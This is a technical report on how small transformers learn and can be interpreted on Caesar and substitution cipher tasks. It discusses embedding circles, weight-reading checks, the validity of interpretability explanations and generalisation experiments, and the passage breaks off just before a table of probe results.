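|x − r_k|² = |x|² − 2(x · r_k) + |r_k|²

The first term does not involve k. The last is the same for every k, because the 26 tables contain the same numbers in different orders. Only the middle term varies, so the shift with the largest dot product has the smallest squared error. The proof would fail if the tables differed in overall size, because a table could then have the largest dot product just because its entries were large.

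Training can produce a head that averages in this way. In the November 2023 puzzle, the model had to give the sign of a running sum. Its only head attended equally to all earlier tokens, so it tracked the mean of the numbers rather than their sum.

### A short message and a longer one

Wilhelm's running example is "d edb", which is "a bay" encrypted with k = 3. The scores below are calculated from his frequency table, with the rotation corrected. Each score is an average over the four letters. Including the space would lower all the scores by the same factor.

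| Shift | Decoded text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | e fec | 0.076 |
| 10 | t utr | 0.068 |
| 16 | n onl | 0.062 |
| 3 | a bay | 0.050 |
| 21 | i jig | 0.040 |

The method picks k = 25, because that turns the repeated "d" into "e". The true shift comes ninth out of 26.

The shift is easier to find in a longer text. "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" looks like a hard case because it contains every letter, which makes its letter frequencies unusually flat. With k = 5, it becomes "ymj vznhp gwtbs ktc ozrux tajw ymj qfed itl".

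One copy of each letter of the alphabet adds the same total, about 1.001, to every shift's score, so the ranking depends only on the other nine letters. In the plaintext these are "t", "h", "e", "e", "u", "r", "o", "o" and "o", whose frequencies add up to 0.719. Dividing by the text's 35 letters gives the true shift a score of (1.001 + 0.719)/35 = 0.049. The next-highest score is 0.043, for k = 15.

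A simpler rule would choose the runner-up, k = 15, by assuming that the most common cipher letter, "t", stands for "e". Comparing the whole table avoids this mistake because k = 15 would also turn other repeated letters into "j" and "x", which are rare in English.

A standard transformer would need one change to get this result, because it adds the average to the residual stream, whereas Wilhelm's code replaces the stream with the average. Without the change, the last letter's own vector would stay in the stream at full strength and outweigh the average. On the sentence about the fox, the network would output k = 7, which turns the final "l" into "e". Writing the average into 27 spare dimensions and having the unembedding read only those avoids the problem.

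### Confidence and the length of the text

In long English text, the right shift scores about 0.066, and the highest-scoring wrong shifts, 11 places away in either direction, score about 0.045 (again calculated from Wilhelm's table). If a network used these scores directly as logits, it would give the right shift a probability of only 4%, barely above chance. Multiplying the unembedding by about 300 would raise that to 99%. Wilhelm only needs the largest score, but a network trained to assign probabilities would have to learn that scale.

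It would do better still with the logarithms of the frequencies. If letters occurred independently, the probability of a text under a given shift would be the product of its letters' frequencies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which the same head and unembedding can compute. On the fox sentence, k = 5 then beats the next best shift by about 150 to 1. On "d edb", the highest-scoring shift is k = 10, which gives "t utr", so the problem there is more the shortness of the message than the choice of score.

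Those odds require a sum over letters, but the head computes an average. It gives the same output for one "e" as for a hundred, although a hundred are much stronger evidence. A network that must predict at every position would therefore give its best guess too much probability early in the text or too little later. If the text has a fixed starting token, a head could partly correct for this by giving that token most of its attention. The total weight on the letters would then grow with their number.

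### Letter frequencies on a circle

Wilhelm points out that nearly any embedding would work as well as the one-hot vectors. This is easy to see when the 27 vectors are linearly independent, because the unembedding can then undo the embedding before it applies the tables. A trained network could therefore use the same method with weights that look nothing like letter frequencies.

A narrower network could place the letters on circles, as it could for a known shift. The average of a text's letters is then a point inside each circle. A shift turns every letter on a circle by the same angle, so it turns their average by that angle too. The unembedding finds k by comparing the direction of this average with the direction of the average for ordinary English, turned by each of the 26 possible angles.

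This works only if English letters pull the average away from the centre, and how far they pull it depends on the frequency f. The calculated distances, on a circle of radius 1, are:

| Frequency f | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.17 |
| 13 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.09 |
| 1, 9, 10, 11 | 0.07 |

With f = 1, which puts the letters in alphabetical order, the common letters are spread around the circle and largely cancel out. With f = 7, the letters "a", "e", "h", "i", "o", "s" and "t" all lie within an arc of 138°. The two shifts closest to the right one on that circle are 11 places away from it in the alphabet, one in either direction. They are also the best wrong shifts for the full tables.

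If training finds this solution, the letter embeddings in the hard version of the January puzzle should show frequencies such as 7, 2 and 5 much more strongly than 1. Nobody seems to have published such a check.

A network could reach high accuracy without using the relation between shifts. Because training includes all 26 shifts, it could learn a separate frequency table for each one without making any table a rotated copy of another. If the network instead represents the shifts on circles, they all share the same few dimensions.

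### What a second layer could add

Spaces stay in place after encryption, which helps a great deal with short messages. A one-letter English word is nearly always "a" or "I", so the lone "d" in "d edb" leaves k = 3 and k = 21, which give "a bay" and "i jig". Both are English, but the letter frequencies favour "a bay", which is correct.

A two-layer transformer could use word boundaries. A first-layer head would attend to the previous token and write it into spare dimensions, so that each position holds its own token and the one before it. A second-layer head would then attend only to positions whose previous token is a space and average the letters there, which gives a separate list of frequencies for the first letters of words. Another head could attend to the spaces and average the letters stored as "previous", which gives the same kind of list for last letters. Far more English words end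 with "e" than begin with it, so the two lists need different tables in the unembedding. Both lists provide additional evidence about the shift.

Letter pairs are harder to use, because averaging positions that each hold two letters only counts each letter twice and loses track of which letters occurred together. But the difference between neighbouring letters is the same under every shift. With k = 3, "th" becomes "wk", and "k" is 14 places after "w" just as "h" is 14 places after "t", counting round the end of the alphabet. Attention scores come from multiplying a query by a key, so a head that represents letters as points on circles can compare positions by the difference between their letters before the network knows k. It could give extra weight to pairs 14 apart and pass on the "w" as probably standing for "t". A difference of 14 is not conclusive evidence of "th", because the letters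 of "es" are also 14 apart.

The easy and medium versions of the January puzzle allow a shortcut. Every word has three letters, so two differences between letters describe its pattern. There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible patterns for 100 words, so one complete word is usually enough to identify the shift. A model trained on these word lists may therefore recognise patterns of differences and make little use of letter frequencies. The hard version has no such short list, so an explanation of the easy model may not apply to the hard one.

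### General substitution ciphers

Shen and Smith trained a model called ALICE on general substitution ciphers, where it must recover a whole scrambled alphabet from the text. This requires about 88 bits of information, compared with 4.7 bits for a shift. The main version of ALICE has 12 layers and 85 million parameters, and learned from 500,000 English quotations.

Wilhelm's head averages all the letters of a text together. ALICE averages separately for each cipher letter. Just before the output, it combines the vectors from every place where, say, "q" occurs, so every "q" must decode to the same letter. Two different cipher letters can still decode to the same one, and in one example the model turned both "m" and "z" into "u". A second version prevents this by making the network output a one-to-one matching of cipher letters to plain letters, which also lets a researcher read the key directly.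 Its error rate on texts under 128 characters was 1.27%, compared with 1.09% for the main version.

Both versions struggled with very short texts. Below about 30 characters, the main version often made five or more errors. At about 75 characters, more than 90% of texts had at most one error. Shen and Smith point out that the errors on short texts agree with the unicity distance, Claude Shannon's estimate of how much ciphertext is needed before only one sensible decoding remains. The unicity distance is proportional to the information in the key, so for a shift it is only about two letters. That is a rough guide, since the four-letter texts "a bay" and "i jig" are shifts of each other.

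Shen and Smith varied the number of training ciphers from 10 to 10,000, keeping the total number of training examples the same, and found that the threshold for working on new ciphers lay between 1,000 and 1,500. The models that failed on new ciphers fitted their training data much faster than the others. With 750 or 1,000 training ciphers, accuracy on new ones started high, then fell quickly and only partly recovered.

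Such a test is hard to do with shifts, because there are so few of them that a network trained on the hidden-shift task normally sees every key many times.

Shen and Smith examined the layers in two ways. First, they passed the vectors from each layer straight to the final output stage, a method called early exit. The error rate fell from layer to layer. In their example, the model settled the frequent letters first, then common words, and finally a coherent sentence. Second, they trained a separate small decoder, or probe, on the vectors from each layer and compared its output with the true text by counting strings of one to eight letters. The counts of single letters already matched well in the early layers, while those of longer strings matched only later. Shen and Smith liken this progression to the way people solve such ciphers.

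The evidence from longer strings is more convincing than the evidence from single letters. Shen and Smith measure the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of counts are in proportion. On Wilhelm's frequency table, a decoder that used all 26 letters equally often would score 0.77. A probe can therefore score well on single letters without identifying which letter each cipher letter stands for. The probes also show what information a layer contains, but later layers may not use it. Disabling the early layers' frequency information would be a better test of whether they do. Shen and Smith do not report such a test.

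### Ciphers learned from pairs in the prompt

A network can also find the key from matched pairs of cipher and plain letters. For a shift cipher, it could subtract the plain letter from the cipher letter in a single pair to get the shift k, then subtract k from the next cipher letter to decrypt it.

Korrapati and colleagues came close to testing this with Vigenère ciphers. A Vigenère cipher with a 32-letter keyword is 32 shift ciphers used in turn, so a pair at one position reveals the shift that applies 32 positions later, usually to a different letter. After 32 pairs, their transformer decoded every letter correctly, even on random letters, where English frequencies are no help. It must therefore have found the shift from one letter and applied it to another.

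These results don't show whether the network subtracts or looks up answers in a large table. The answer depends on three letters: the cipher and plain letters of the earlier pair, and the new cipher letter. There are 26³ = 17,576 such combinations, and the model trained on more than 250,000 prompts, which probably included most of them. Leaving some combinations out of training and then testing the model on them would separate the two explanations.

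With fewer than 32 pairs, the model did much better than simple baselines on English text, but on random letters it did only about as well as a frequency-based guess. It evidently relies on the frequencies of English letters when the prompt doesn't reveal the shift.

Korrapati and colleagues also tested the same model on keywords of other lengths. With 16 letters, it reached high accuracy, but only after 32 pairs, twice as many as necessary. With 20 letters, it stayed near chance no matter how many pairs it was given. They conclude that the model had become tied to a cycle of 32. A head that always attends to the pair 32 places back would explain both results. That pair uses the same keyword letter when the keyword has 16 letters, because 32 is a multiple of 16, but not when it has 20.

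If that explanation is right, the model should also solve an ordinary Caesar cipher, which is a Vigenère cipher with a one-letter keyword. It should need 32 pairs, even though the first pair is enough to work out the shift.

A model trained on keywords of 4 to 32 letters still levelled off at around 70% accuracy, even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt, while a program that tried every keyword length reached 100% after 32 pairs. The model had to work out both the shifts and how often they repeated. A transformer trained only on Caesar ciphers would only need to find one shift, which any earlier pair reveals.

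## Reading a trained model's weights and checking the reading

Accuracy alone did not show whether Korrapati and colleagues' network subtracts letters or looks up answers. In a small network, one can search the weights for the method. The procedure below is for a one-layer transformer with a 26-letter alphabet, and its main checks come from Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. The figures for ciphers are calculations, not published results.

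### Five steps for a 26-letter model

1. Feed in each letter and record its 26 logits.
2. Check whether the resulting logit table is the same along each shifted diagonal.
3. Take the Fourier transform of the embeddings over alphabet position.
4. Remove one frequency at a time and rerun the network.
5. Turn a letter's vector by one step and see whether the output moves one letter.

The first step is to subtract each row's average from the entries in that row of the table, because adding a constant to all 26 scores does not change the softmax output. A given-shift network has a separate table for each shift. If the network has no MLP and its attention weights are fixed, the table is the sum of one part from the direct path and one from each head, so one can see which path applies the shift.

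A shifted diagonal contains all the entries with the same distance from input to output, such as "a" to "d", "b" to "e" and "z" to "c". In a rotation solution, the score depends only on that distance, so each diagonal repeats one number 26 times. The check excludes the diagonal of correct answers because its scores are high in any accurate network. In a rotation solution, the averages of the other 25 diagonals explain all the variation among the remaining 650 entries. If the wrong letters' scores were unrelated, the averages would explain only about 4% of it.

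A network with a low result may still have learned a rule. A given-shift network that used the Pizza on a single circle would get about 81%, because its scores are weaker for some letters than for others. An untied fixed-shift network may have its letters on a circle in some other order, which would also fail the test. That circle would still appear in the logit table as a pair of singular vectors with equal singular values.

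For the third step, write E(p) for the vector of letter p and compute two sums over the alphabet for each frequency f:

- C = sum of cos(2πfp/26) × E(p)
- S = sum of sin(2πfp/26) × E(p)

The power at that frequency is the sum of the squared lengths of C and S, or half that sum for f = 13. With the average embedding subtracted, random vectors would have about 8% of their total power at each frequency from 1 to 12 and 4% at 13. A trained rotation solution should have most of its power at a few frequencies.

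Some of those frequencies may have no effect on the output, which is the reason for the fourth step. For frequencies below 13, the part of a letter's vector at frequency f is

(cos(2πfp/26) × C + sin(2πfp/26) × S) / 13

We can subtract this part from every letter and measure the probability of the correct answer. Removing one circle lowers this probability to about 28% in the solution with two equal circles, f = 1 and f = 5, but only from 99% to 98% in a perfectly even lookup table.

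The last step replaces p with p + 1 in that formula at each frequency the network uses and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. With k = 3, the vector for "h" should then produce "l" instead of "k". If the network uses the two-circle solution, turning only the f = 5 circle by one step should also change the output to "l", while turning only the f = 1 circle should leave it at "k". Turning both by half a step should leave "k" and "l" tied. A network with an MLP might fail the half-step test even if it uses circles, because training never included an input halfway between two adjacent letters.

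### Why a shift head fails the copying test

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect heads that copy. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding gives a 26 by 26 matrix M, which turns a one-hot letter into the scores the head adds. An eigenvector v of M is a set of weights on the letters that M only scales by a number λ, the eigenvalue, so Mv = λv. If λ is positive, that weighted group of letters raises its own scores. For an ideal copying head, M is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1.

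An ideal shift head moves each letter's weight k places forward, which means that (Mv)(c) = v(c − k). Take the wave v(p) = exp(−2πifp/26), where i is the square root of −1 and exp of an imaginary number is a point on a circle of radius 1. Then

(Mv)(c) = exp(−2πif(c − k)/26) = exp(2πifk/26) × v(c)

Each wave is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue exp(2πifk/26). For k = 3, the 26 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle, and half of them have a negative real part. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to the sum of its main diagonal. For every shift except k = 0, that sum is zero because no letter raises its own score.

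One way to summarise copying is to divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their sizes. The calculated results for k = 3 are:

| Head | Copying score |
|---|---|
| Ideal copying head (k = 0), for comparison | 1 |
| Ideal shift head | 0 |
| One circle, f = 1 | 0.75 |
| One circle, f = 5 | −0.89 |
| Two equal circles, f = 1 and 5 | −0.07 |
| Random matrix | about 0 |

The test would miss an ideal shift head, because the head's positive and negative eigenvalues would balance, as Elhage and colleagues expect for a random matrix. It would also mistake a head that uses the f = 1 circle for a copying head, because "h" is close to its answer "k" on that circle, so the head raises the score of "h" as well.

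One can find a shift head by moving the output letters back k places, for each possible k, and applying the copying test each time. For every head in the table that shifts by 3, the score rises to 1 at k = 3. Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. It is therefore worth checking the individual letters too.

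The eigenvalues alone can't identify a Caesar cipher. They stay the same if we rename the letters the same way in the inputs and outputs, so any substitution with a single cycle of 26 has the same eigenvalues as the shift k = 3. The eigenvectors distinguish a shift from these other substitutions, because only a shift has eigenvectors that are waves in alphabetical order.

### Circles missing from the usual plot

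Researchers often examine embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. A plot of the top two directions may not show the circles at all. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a published set of training runs, includes one-layer transformers for the moduli 53 and 113. Both answer every pair correctly, but their PCA plots look the same before training, after memorisation and after generalisation.

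Each network learned four frequencies of similar strength, which together made up 96% of the embedding's variance at modulus 53 and 92% at modulus 113. Each frequency forms a circle, and four circles need eight directions, so the top two PCA directions contained only 29% and 30% of the variance and mixed several circles. When 575-lab plotted each frequency in its own plane, the circles were clear. Between 97.6% and 99.6% of the variation in each plane was at the intended frequency, a measure the lab calls purity.

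Purity is less reliable for a cipher with 26 letters than for arithmetic on 113 numbers. The plane is chosen to favour one frequency, so even random vectors score about 50%, according to 575-lab. The calculated baseline is about 54% for 113 numbers in 128 dimensions, but about 85% for 26 letters, because fewer other frequencies interfere. Untrained embeddings could therefore produce a circle that looks neat. A frequency's share of the total variance is a more reliable measure, since random vectors give each circle about 8% however wide the network is.

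The same setup can also produce different circles. An earlier run at modulus 113, with the same settings, seed and data, ended with five frequencies instead of four. 575-lab attributes this to rounding differences on the graphics processor. A reading therefore applies to one saved set of weights, and anyone checking it needs those weights.

### A network without the rule

The opposite mistake is to assume that an accurate network must contain the rule that produced its training data. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged researchers to explain a one-layer transformer that labels pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. They had to find the hidden labelling function and the network's mechanism. The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly.

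The solvers found that attention mattered little, since fixing every head's attention at its average left about 93% of the labels unchanged. In this simplified network, the MLP receives a sum of one vector for each input number. Two directions in that sum act as filters, and the network outputs 1 roughly when both filters' outputs are above a threshold. To test this, the solvers swapped activations between inputs that are equivalent under their account. About 94% of the full network's labels were still correct.

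They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes formed by the labels and filled in the gaps, instead of learning the labelling function. Casper agreed that this was not a failure of interpretability in general, but saw it as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs.

The input format was the same as in Nanda and colleagues' network, with two numbers below 113 and a fixed final token, so the format doesn't guarantee a circular solution. The network stored its memorised answers more compactly than a plain list would. Four lists of 114 numbers, far fewer than the 12,769 pairs, reproduced at least 91.5% of the labels. A cipher network could likewise have compact weights without using the shift rule.

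Anyone who examines a cipher network already knows the rule, so it is easy for them to find what they expect. Running the same five steps on the control network, with an unrelated scrambled alphabet for each shift, would show how often those steps produce apparent structure where there is no rule.

### Checking each step of an explanation

In *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue that the field has no agreed standard for judging a claimed mechanism. They propose treating the explanation as a program whose steps match the network's components. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back into activations. For a shift by 3, the program might turn a letter into an angle, increase the angle and turn it back into a letter.

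Their four main axioms say that, for nearly all inputs:

1. running the program from the start to any step gives the symbols that one would read from the network at that point;
2. each step gives the right symbols when it starts from those read from the network just before it;
3. replacing the first part of the network with the matching part of the program leaves the output unchanged;
4. replacing any single component leaves the output unchanged.

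The first and third axioms catch errors that build up across steps. Three steps that are each wrong 2% of the time could together be wrong 6% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues gave evidence resembling the second and fourth axioms, but not the first and third. The criticism is fair, though a one-layer network has few steps in which errors can build up.

For ciphers, a more serious problem is that the axioms also accept a lookup table. Suppose the program's symbols are letters and its only rule is a list of 26 answers. Each letter has its own vector, so one can translate exactly between letters and vectors, and all four axioms hold. A program that adds 3 can satisfy them too. Palumbo and colleagues answer this objection by saying that the axioms are necessary but may not be sufficient. The axioms can still reject a false account of the steps, and with 26 letters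 one can check every case instead of estimating an error rate.

### More than one circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every subset of its parts.

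Eighty-five circuits gave perfect answers without the rest of the network. On average, each one allowed about 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons. A search for places where the network might implement either of two possible algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. The problem was worse in wider networks. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

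*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a similar tie in a toy network, where several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, a measure of whether a component is enough to restore the normal output.

Some of these ties come from a weak test. By accuracy alone, the two-circle cipher network has three perfect circuits: each circle on its own, and both together. Comparing probabilities breaks the tie, because only the two circles together reach 99%.

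Other differences between explanations have no effect on the computation. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. It therefore makes sense to say which plane a circle lies in, but its coordinates have no special meaning.

Méloux and colleagues themselves offer a more general reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and helps people control it. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics, which describe different entities but make the same predictions. This reply works well for someone who wants to edit a cipher network, but is less satisfying if the goal is to learn whether the network stores a table or a rule, because the competing explanations may give different answers.

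Training can also reduce the number of explanations that fit a network. Méloux and colleagues found fewer when one network learned several logic gates at once, up to four. A given-shift network has to apply 26 ciphers with the same weights, so it may allow fewer explanations than a fixed-shift network, but nobody seems to have tested this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead trains transformers in which most weights are zero, and warns that circuits found by other methods may partly reflect the researcher's choice of abstractions.

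### How flexible the translation may be

Causal abstraction is a formal way to compare an algorithm with a network. The two match if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. For example, a network that shifts letters by 3 turns "h" into "k" and "m" into "p". If certain activations represent the input letter, copying them from the "m" run into the "h" run should change the output from "k" to "p".

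The result depends on how one translates between variables and activations. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotating the activations so that a circle lines up with two coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any one-to-one translation is allowed, every algorithm matches every network under certain assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different activations, every layer can still lead to any output, and the network solves the task. A flexible enough translation can then treat each activation separately and assign it whatever role the algorithm requires.

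Their experiments show that this problem arises in practice. They tested language models on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible translation, an algorithm for this task matched randomly initialised models almost perfectly, even though those models could not do the task. With linear translations, the match followed the models' actual performance more closely.

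In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction but agree that the choice of translation matters. In one of their examples, a circuit stores the result of comparing one pair of bits and then stores the final answer. A one-to-one relabelling turns it into a circuit that also stores a comparison of a second pair. They argue that questions about translation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

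Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their flexible translation failed on test sentences with names that were not in the data used to fit it. But it worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary test set can be too easy. The reply is convincing if the test includes cases that a memorised translation could not cover.

With only 26 letters, even a linear translation can be too flexible. If the embedding has at least 26 dimensions and the letters' vectors are linearly independent, some linear map will place the letters on any circle, in any order. The one-step turn has the same weakness if it includes all 13 frequencies, because it then replaces the vector for "h" with the vector for "i", so any accurate network will give the correct output. The turn is informative only when it changes a few frequencies and leaves the rest of the vector for "h" in place. Another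 safeguard is to fit the circles on 20 letters and predict where the other six lie.

### What an explanation of 26 answers can add

Running every input through a cipher network shows whether it encrypts correctly, so an explanation of the network's weights is useful only if it predicts something else, such as the effect of editing them.

One such test would be to turn a shift by 3 into a shift by 4. If the network uses the circles f = 1 and f = 5 in alphabetical order, rotating them by an extra 13.8° and 69.2°, respectively, between the embedding and unembedding should make all 26 answers correct for a shift by 4. An untied fixed-shift network could give the same original answers with its letters in a scrambled order on a single circle. Rotating that circle by one place would produce a scrambled cipher instead of a shift by 4, so the edit would show which network had the alphabet's order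 in its weights.

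## Testing on shifts and combinations left out of training

Editing the weights can give a network a new shift from outside. A network that has learned a general rule might also apply a new shift without any editing. Three tests demand more of a network than held-out pairs do:

- a new shift value, such as k = 7 for a network trained only on other shifts
- a new combination of known operations, such as a shift by 3 followed by reversing the word
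- more repetitions than in training, such as five shifts by 3 in a row after training on one to three

Testing a model on new shifts overlaps with testing it on new combinations of shifts, because a shift by 3 followed by a shift by 4 is a shift by 7, and so are seven shifts by 1. The model never learns the token for a shift left out of training, so a fair test describes that shift using parts that do appear in training, such as pairs of original and shifted letters or a repeated instruction to shift by 1.

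### Rotation by 13 in new combinations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* tests networks on new combinations of operations, using short strings of capital letters. The two main operations are rotation by 13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet and turns APPL into NCCY, and a "move", which takes the first letter to the end and turns APPL into PPLA. Each task applies two operations in a row, and the network writes the intermediate string before the answer, a format called chain of thought. The networks range from two layers with 62,000 parameters to 26 layers with 3 billion parameters.

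On combinations from training, every answer was right. The results on new combinations were:

| Training tasks | Test task | Intermediate string right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move, move–rotate, move–move | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move | move–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| move–rotate | rotate–move | 0% | 100% |

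Accuracy was also 0% on an operation that never appeared in training, but no network could have done better, because the label for that operation was an untrained token.

In the first two rows, the network got the first operation right and the second wrong, although it had been trained on both. The paper attributes this to copying the most similar pattern from training. The training tasks made such copying easy. In the first row, the only training task that starts with a move continues with a rotation, so a network can get every training example right by always rotating after a move, whatever the second label is. In the second row, it can do the same by always moving after a rotation.

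The 0.01% fits this explanation, because the shortcut gives the right answer by coincidence on a few strings, such as ANAN. This happens when each letter is the rotation of the one before it, which is true of 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or 0.006% (calculated for this report). The paper's appendix gives the 0.01% as 0.1% in one place, probably by mistake.

The apparent success in the last two rows is misleading because rotating the letters and moving them give the same result in either order. The network wrote the intermediate string from its training task and still reached the right answer. For moves and reversals, where order matters, a network trained on one order got nothing right in the other. Letter shifts always give the same result in either order, so testing a cipher network on "5 then 3" after training it on "3 then 5" would reveal nothing. A better test would train the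 network on a shift by 3 followed by many different shifts, leaving out only "3 then 5".

When test strings used letters from training in a new order, exact matches fell from 100% to 0%, even though a rule that rotates each letter separately would work in any order. Networks trained only on four-letter strings also failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. A cipher network could likewise learn a separate rule for each position, so its training text should place every letter in every position and vary in length.

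The paper concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data. Its experiments support this for networks trained on very few combinations, but its theory adds little support. The main theorem caps the test error at the training error plus a sampling term and 2B times the distance between the training and test data, where B is the largest possible error. If the two sets share no examples, that distance is 1, and the cap is higher than any possible error. The same cap applies to held-out pairs in modular addition, where networks reach nearly 100% accuracy. In a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks become more novel, but the proof assumes that each new element multiplies that chance by a factor below 1.

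### What a few new examples can add

Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, quickly fixed the failures on new combinations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* reports that about 0.015% of the new data was generally enough, which would be about 69 of all possible four-letter strings. The paper describes fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar data.

I read the result more favourably, because a network that stored whole strings could not generalise from 69 examples to hundreds of thousands of others, so this one must have reused something it already had. It may still have used a table of letters, since 69 random strings would include most letters in most positions.

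A similar test could show whether a given-shift network trained on some of the 25 shifts has learned a rule or stored a table for each shift. Researchers would add a token for a new shift, freeze every other weight, and train the new token's vector on five letters. A network that rotates letters around a circle needs to learn only an angle, so it should then get most of the other 21 letters right. If the network stores an unrelated table for each shift, training on five letters won't help it with the rest. Nobody seems to have published this test.

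### From small networks to large ones

Small networks trained on a single artificial task may be a poor guide to large language models, which learn from far more varied operations and combinations. The paper first responds that its results followed the same pattern at every network size it tested. Larger networks did better on familiar tasks and learned faster from fine-tuning, but they also failed on new combinations.

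Its second reply uses two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, both answered the trained combinations perfectly. On new combinations, LLaMA3 got 8.52% right and Qwen3 got 0.01%.

This is weaker evidence about large models than it appears. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one narrow format. That much practice could teach a large model to ignore abilities it already had, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow training than about size. The paper acknowledges that its artificial tasks leave out much of the complexity of language, and that no one outside the companies that build large models knows what those models were trained on. Large models' uneven accuracy across shifts is more direct evidence.

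### What reinforcement learning extends

Fine-tuning shows the network correct answers, while reinforcement learning only rewards answers that the network produces itself. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the network writes several answers to each question, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, using four-layer networks with about 45 million parameters. One operation replaces every character according to a fixed rearrangement of the alphabet, which would be a Caesar cipher if it moved every letter the same number of places. The other moves the first character to the end. Each network trained on 67 million examples, then on 2,000 fine-tuning examples, and finally on 1,000 questions with GRPO.

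A network trained only on "replace twice" and "move twice" got 0% on a replacement combined with a move, and GRPO didn't help. These training tasks allow a shortcut like the one in the rotation experiments, because the second operation always repeats the first. When mixed tasks made up 2.5% of the initial training data, accuracy on them rose to 75%. GRPO then added up to 6 percentage points for one order of the operations and 10 for the other.

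Ni and colleagues explain the limit with a formula. Let Q be the probability that the network answers correctly before GRPO, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original network. At the theoretical optimum,

probability of a correct answer = aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β)

With a = 100, a network that is right 1% of the time would improve to 50%, and one that is right 0.01% of the time would improve to only 1%. If Q is 0, nothing changes.

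But the formula does not explain the failures in these experiments. The combination tests used β = 0.005, which makes a about 7 × 10⁸⁶. At that value, the optimum would be nearly 100% for almost any Q above zero, and softmax never makes a probability exactly zero. A more likely obstacle is that the network had only eight attempts per question over 60 training steps. If all eight attempts are wrong, they earn the same reward, and GRPO has no better answer to reinforce.

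One exception fits this explanation. Networks trained on two and three replacements got 0% on single replacements, but GRPO on single replacements raised their accuracy by 6 points despite no earlier exposure. These networks already write the correct single replacement as their first intermediate string, so they only have to stop there to earn a reward.

The length of the answer would therefore matter a great deal for a cipher network. If the network guesses evenly among 26 letters for a shift it has never practised, eight attempts at one letter will include a correct one about 27% of the time, but an attempt at a five-letter word will succeed only about once in 12 million. GRPO could teach the new shift one letter at a time, but the network might only memorize a table of letters. To check for this, an experimenter should withhold some letters from the rewarded questions and test the network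 on them.

### More repetitions than in training

Repeating an operation should be easier than combining two different ones, but networks trained on a fixed number of steps tend to use that number even when the task requires a different one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* describes a network trained to rotate strings by 13 letters twice. Given the task of rotating AABD once, it produced some extra letters and ended with AABD, the result of rotating twice. Rotation by 13 is a poor test of counting, because any odd number of rotations gives the same result as one.

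The replacement operation in the GRPO study is more demanding because repeating it can keep producing new strings. Ni and colleagues found that networks trained on one and two replacements scored 0% on tasks with three, both before and after GRPO. When the initial training included some three-step tasks, accuracy on them improved by 8 to 39 points, and it improved most when they made up a third of the data. A network trained on one or two shifts by 3 would therefore probably fail at three in a row, even if it had separately learned to shift by 9.

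A network that reuses its layers might be better suited to repetition. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) studies looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. Each prompt lists the links of a random ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, and the model must output the node H steps after a given start. This is a shift by H in a scrambled 16-letter alphabet that changes with every prompt.

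One experiment compared a four-layer block used eight times, with 3.2 million parameters, to an ordinary 32-layer transformer with 25.7 million. A run counted as a success if it reached 80% accuracy for every H from 1 to 15.

| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Looping made the task easier to learn over a wider range of settings, but the ordinary model could learn it too. Neither model did well on a ring of 32 nodes. The looped model solved the first six step counts in one of three runs, and the ordinary model never got beyond a single step.

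Sesodia and colleagues also trained linear probes to find where each intermediate node becomes readable inside the network. For H = 4, one pair of runs at the middle learning rate gave these layers, counting every pass through the looped block:

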